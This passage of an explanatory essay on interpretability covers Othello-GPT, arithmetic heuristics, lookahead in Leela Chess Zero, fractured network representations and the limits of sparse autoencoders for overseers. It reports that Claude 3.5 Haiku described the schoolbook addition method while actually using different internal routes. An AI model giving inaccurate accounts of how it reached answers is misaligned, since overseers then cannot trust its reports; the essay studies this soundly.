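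Othello-GPT also seems to stop using its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. A separate analysis in 2024 found many narrow rules in the network, including one that updates certain squares only when the last move was to A4 and particular squares next to it are occupied. It also found neurons that track how far the game has gone and make moves common at that stage more likely. These findings may help explain why the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested could choose legal moves yet get the board wrong. The interventions show that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it, but not that it does so for every move.

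### Sums by several routes

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models did ordinary arithmetic. They found that the models used many partial rules, which the researchers called a bag of heuristics, rather than memorised sums or the method taught in schools. Each rule raises the scores of some answers, perhaps those within a certain range or those that are even. No single rule determines the answer, but together they often score one answer clearly above the rest.

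In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz report that the model used one route to estimate the total at roughly 92 and others to work out that the last digit should be 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

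Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add separately, by getting better at predicting the answers. Its explanation described a correct way to add, but not the method it had just used. People make the same kind of mistake, as the psychologists' subjects did when they tried to explain how a helicopter takes off.

This weakens any test that treats an explanation as evidence of method. Claude would probably have passed the test that Krenn and colleagues proposed if the subject had been addition. Beger and colleagues found that models' answers usually matched their stated rules, but a match doesn't show that the model used the rule. Claude's answer also matched its stated rule, because the method it described and the method it used both give 95.

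Wrong answers might not reveal the difference either. Suppose the rough estimate had been 88 instead of 92, and the model had combined it only with the last digit. The model would then have answered 85, the nearest number ending in 5, which is also the answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the one.

An explanation can still show what a system knows. Claude can correctly describe how to carry digits, and it may use that method if it writes out each step before answering. An overseer who wants evidence of the method behind a quick answer does better to ask a what-if question, because the system must then produce a new answer by whatever method it has. A request for an explanation may only make it recite a method.

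### Finding search inside a chess network

A chess network may work through future moves internally even when it runs without a search program. A test that cuts an outside search program's budget would not detect this. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead in this way.

Researchers took chess puzzles and made a slightly altered copy of each, in which the best move was different. They then copied a chess-playing network's activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. For most squares, this had little effect on the network's choice of move, but the effect was large for the square the player would move to on their second turn, after the opponent's reply. The network's choice of first move therefore depended on what it had computed about a later move.

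A simple probe could also predict that later move from the activations with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated one line clearly best. The probe might have succeeded only because strong first moves and strong second moves tend to go together, but the interventions make that explanation much less likely.

So inspection can detect at least part of a search. The evidence shows a network following one good line for two or three moves, which is less than comparing many lines and keeping the best, and it comes from tactical puzzles in which one line stands out. Still, the finding blurs the contrast between search and immediate judgement, because some of what looks like judgement from outside may be a short search inside the network.

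### The same picture from different networks

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others in the usual way to draw the same pictures, including one of a skull.

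The two networks produced similar skulls but differed greatly inside. In the bred network, changing a single parameter could open or close the skull's mouth without altering the rest of the face. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. As Freeborn explains, Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, meaning that it splits one ability into disconnected pieces and mixes them with parts of other abilities.

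No behavioural test could distinguish two networks that gave the same colour at every point in a picture. An overseer who only wanted that picture would have no reason to prefer one network. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to alter the picture or build on the network, because the bred network contains something like a mouth that can be moved. For software that a supplier keeps updating, a similar difference could determine whether repairing one fault creates others.

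These networks are tiny, however, and they differ in how they were made as well as in structure. The comparison shows that networks with the same outputs can have very different internals, but not how common this is in large models or how often it causes failures.

### Three tiers and a mixture

Beckmann and Queloz, whose later papers defend relying on understanding, use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models:

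- Conceptual understanding links the different appearances of one thing. Claude's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge is an example, because it responded to names, descriptions and pictures of the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding links such concepts into facts and may keep those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a procedure that produces them, as the circle method does for sums.

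The tiers describe mechanisms, so a single model can have all three and still answer some questions from memory. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". When Claude was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it used one route that favoured sports in general and another that led from his name to basketball. These routes support each other, but a poor route can also override a good one. Some language models contain a mechanism that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the subject matter.

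In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues developed a way to measure the mixture of stored answers and reusable methods across a whole model. They identified parameters that many different inputs depend on, and others that matter only for particular inputs. Removing the second group sharply reduced the model's ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact. This suggests that stored answers and reusable methods are at least partly located in different parts of a model.

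Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such a model can't earn the trust we give to someone who works from a few principles, because good answers don't reveal which mechanisms produced them. They accept that people use rules of thumb too, but add that people can notice this and override the rules.

A model that uses parallel routes can still be reliable. The circle method also adds up five imprecise calculations, and it is nearly perfect because each one corrects the others on every possible sum. An overseer needs to know whether the rules together cover the cases that will arise. Researchers could establish this for sums modulo 113, but few real subjects have a complete list of cases.

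Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. For Freeborn, understanding comes in degrees, and it is greater when an inner model is more compact and its predictions still hold under more changes in irrelevant details. By this standard, networks often understand their subjects, but their understanding is typically fractured. It consists of separate rules that each work in one region and are expressed in terms that don't match the subject's natural variables.

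Freeborn argues that training produces patchworks for three reasons. Large networks have room for them. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to reach a set of local rules before a general one. Once those rules make few errors, nothing pushes the network to reorganise them unless training also rewards simplicity. The small addition network's training did reward simplicity, and addition has a simple rule to find.

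Freeborn's standard can be easy to meet. In one experiment, Freeborn trained a network on values at 262,144 points in and around a doughnut shape. The network learned a surface with exactly one hole without being told about holes, and Freeborn counts this as understanding that property. But any reasonably accurate copy of a doughnut has a hole, and a separate program had to draw the surface and find the hole. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system, so the claim is partly about the researcher's own design.

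Beckmann and Queloz apply their tiers directly to language models, while Freeborn leaves those models for later. Freeborn thinks researchers must first ask whether a model understands language, and only then whether this gives it an understanding of the world. This is a useful warning for diagnostic software, because a model may have an excellent internal record of how doctors write about a disease. A probe that finds this record won't show whether it tracks the disease itself or only the writing.

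### How far the methods reach

The most complete explanations still concern small networks and simple tasks. In April 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* reported that a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, also learned to do modular addition with trigonometric identities. This extends the finding to a very different kind of network, but the task is the same one Nanda and colleagues used, and the detailed analysis covers only the simplest version, with a single image for each number.

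For larger models, Anthropic's researchers developed tools in 2025 that automatically trace the main routes from a single prompt to its answer. They have found routes for planning a poem, suggesting a medical diagnosis and refusing an unsafe request. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they also found a mechanism that detects when a line of text is nearly full by rotating internal representations in a way that resembles the circle method. Tracing one prompt doesn't establish which route the model will take on the next, so an overseer who relies on a few hundred traces is again inferring general behaviour from a sample.

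The tools for inspecting a model can mislead. Models represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. To separate them, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. This is how they found the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. But a 2025 study reported that the same technique can find interpretable items in networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A list of sensible-looking concepts is therefore weak evidence until interventions show what those concepts do in the model.

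The same caution applies to the ConceptARC puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' activity grouped the puzzles by operation, but such a grouping can exist without affecting the answers. Inspection also requires access to a model's parameters and activations, which companies rarely give to customers of their best models.

Finding a correct mechanism in a model also doesn't guarantee that the mechanism determines the model's answers. In the addition network, the general method was forming for thousands of training passes while most answers to unseen sums were still wrong. If researchers found that a hospital's software had an accurate internal model of a disease, the doctor with the odd case would have more reason to hope its diagnosis was right than a benchmark score gives her. She would still need to know whether the diagnosis came from that internal model or from a phrase in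 the notes.
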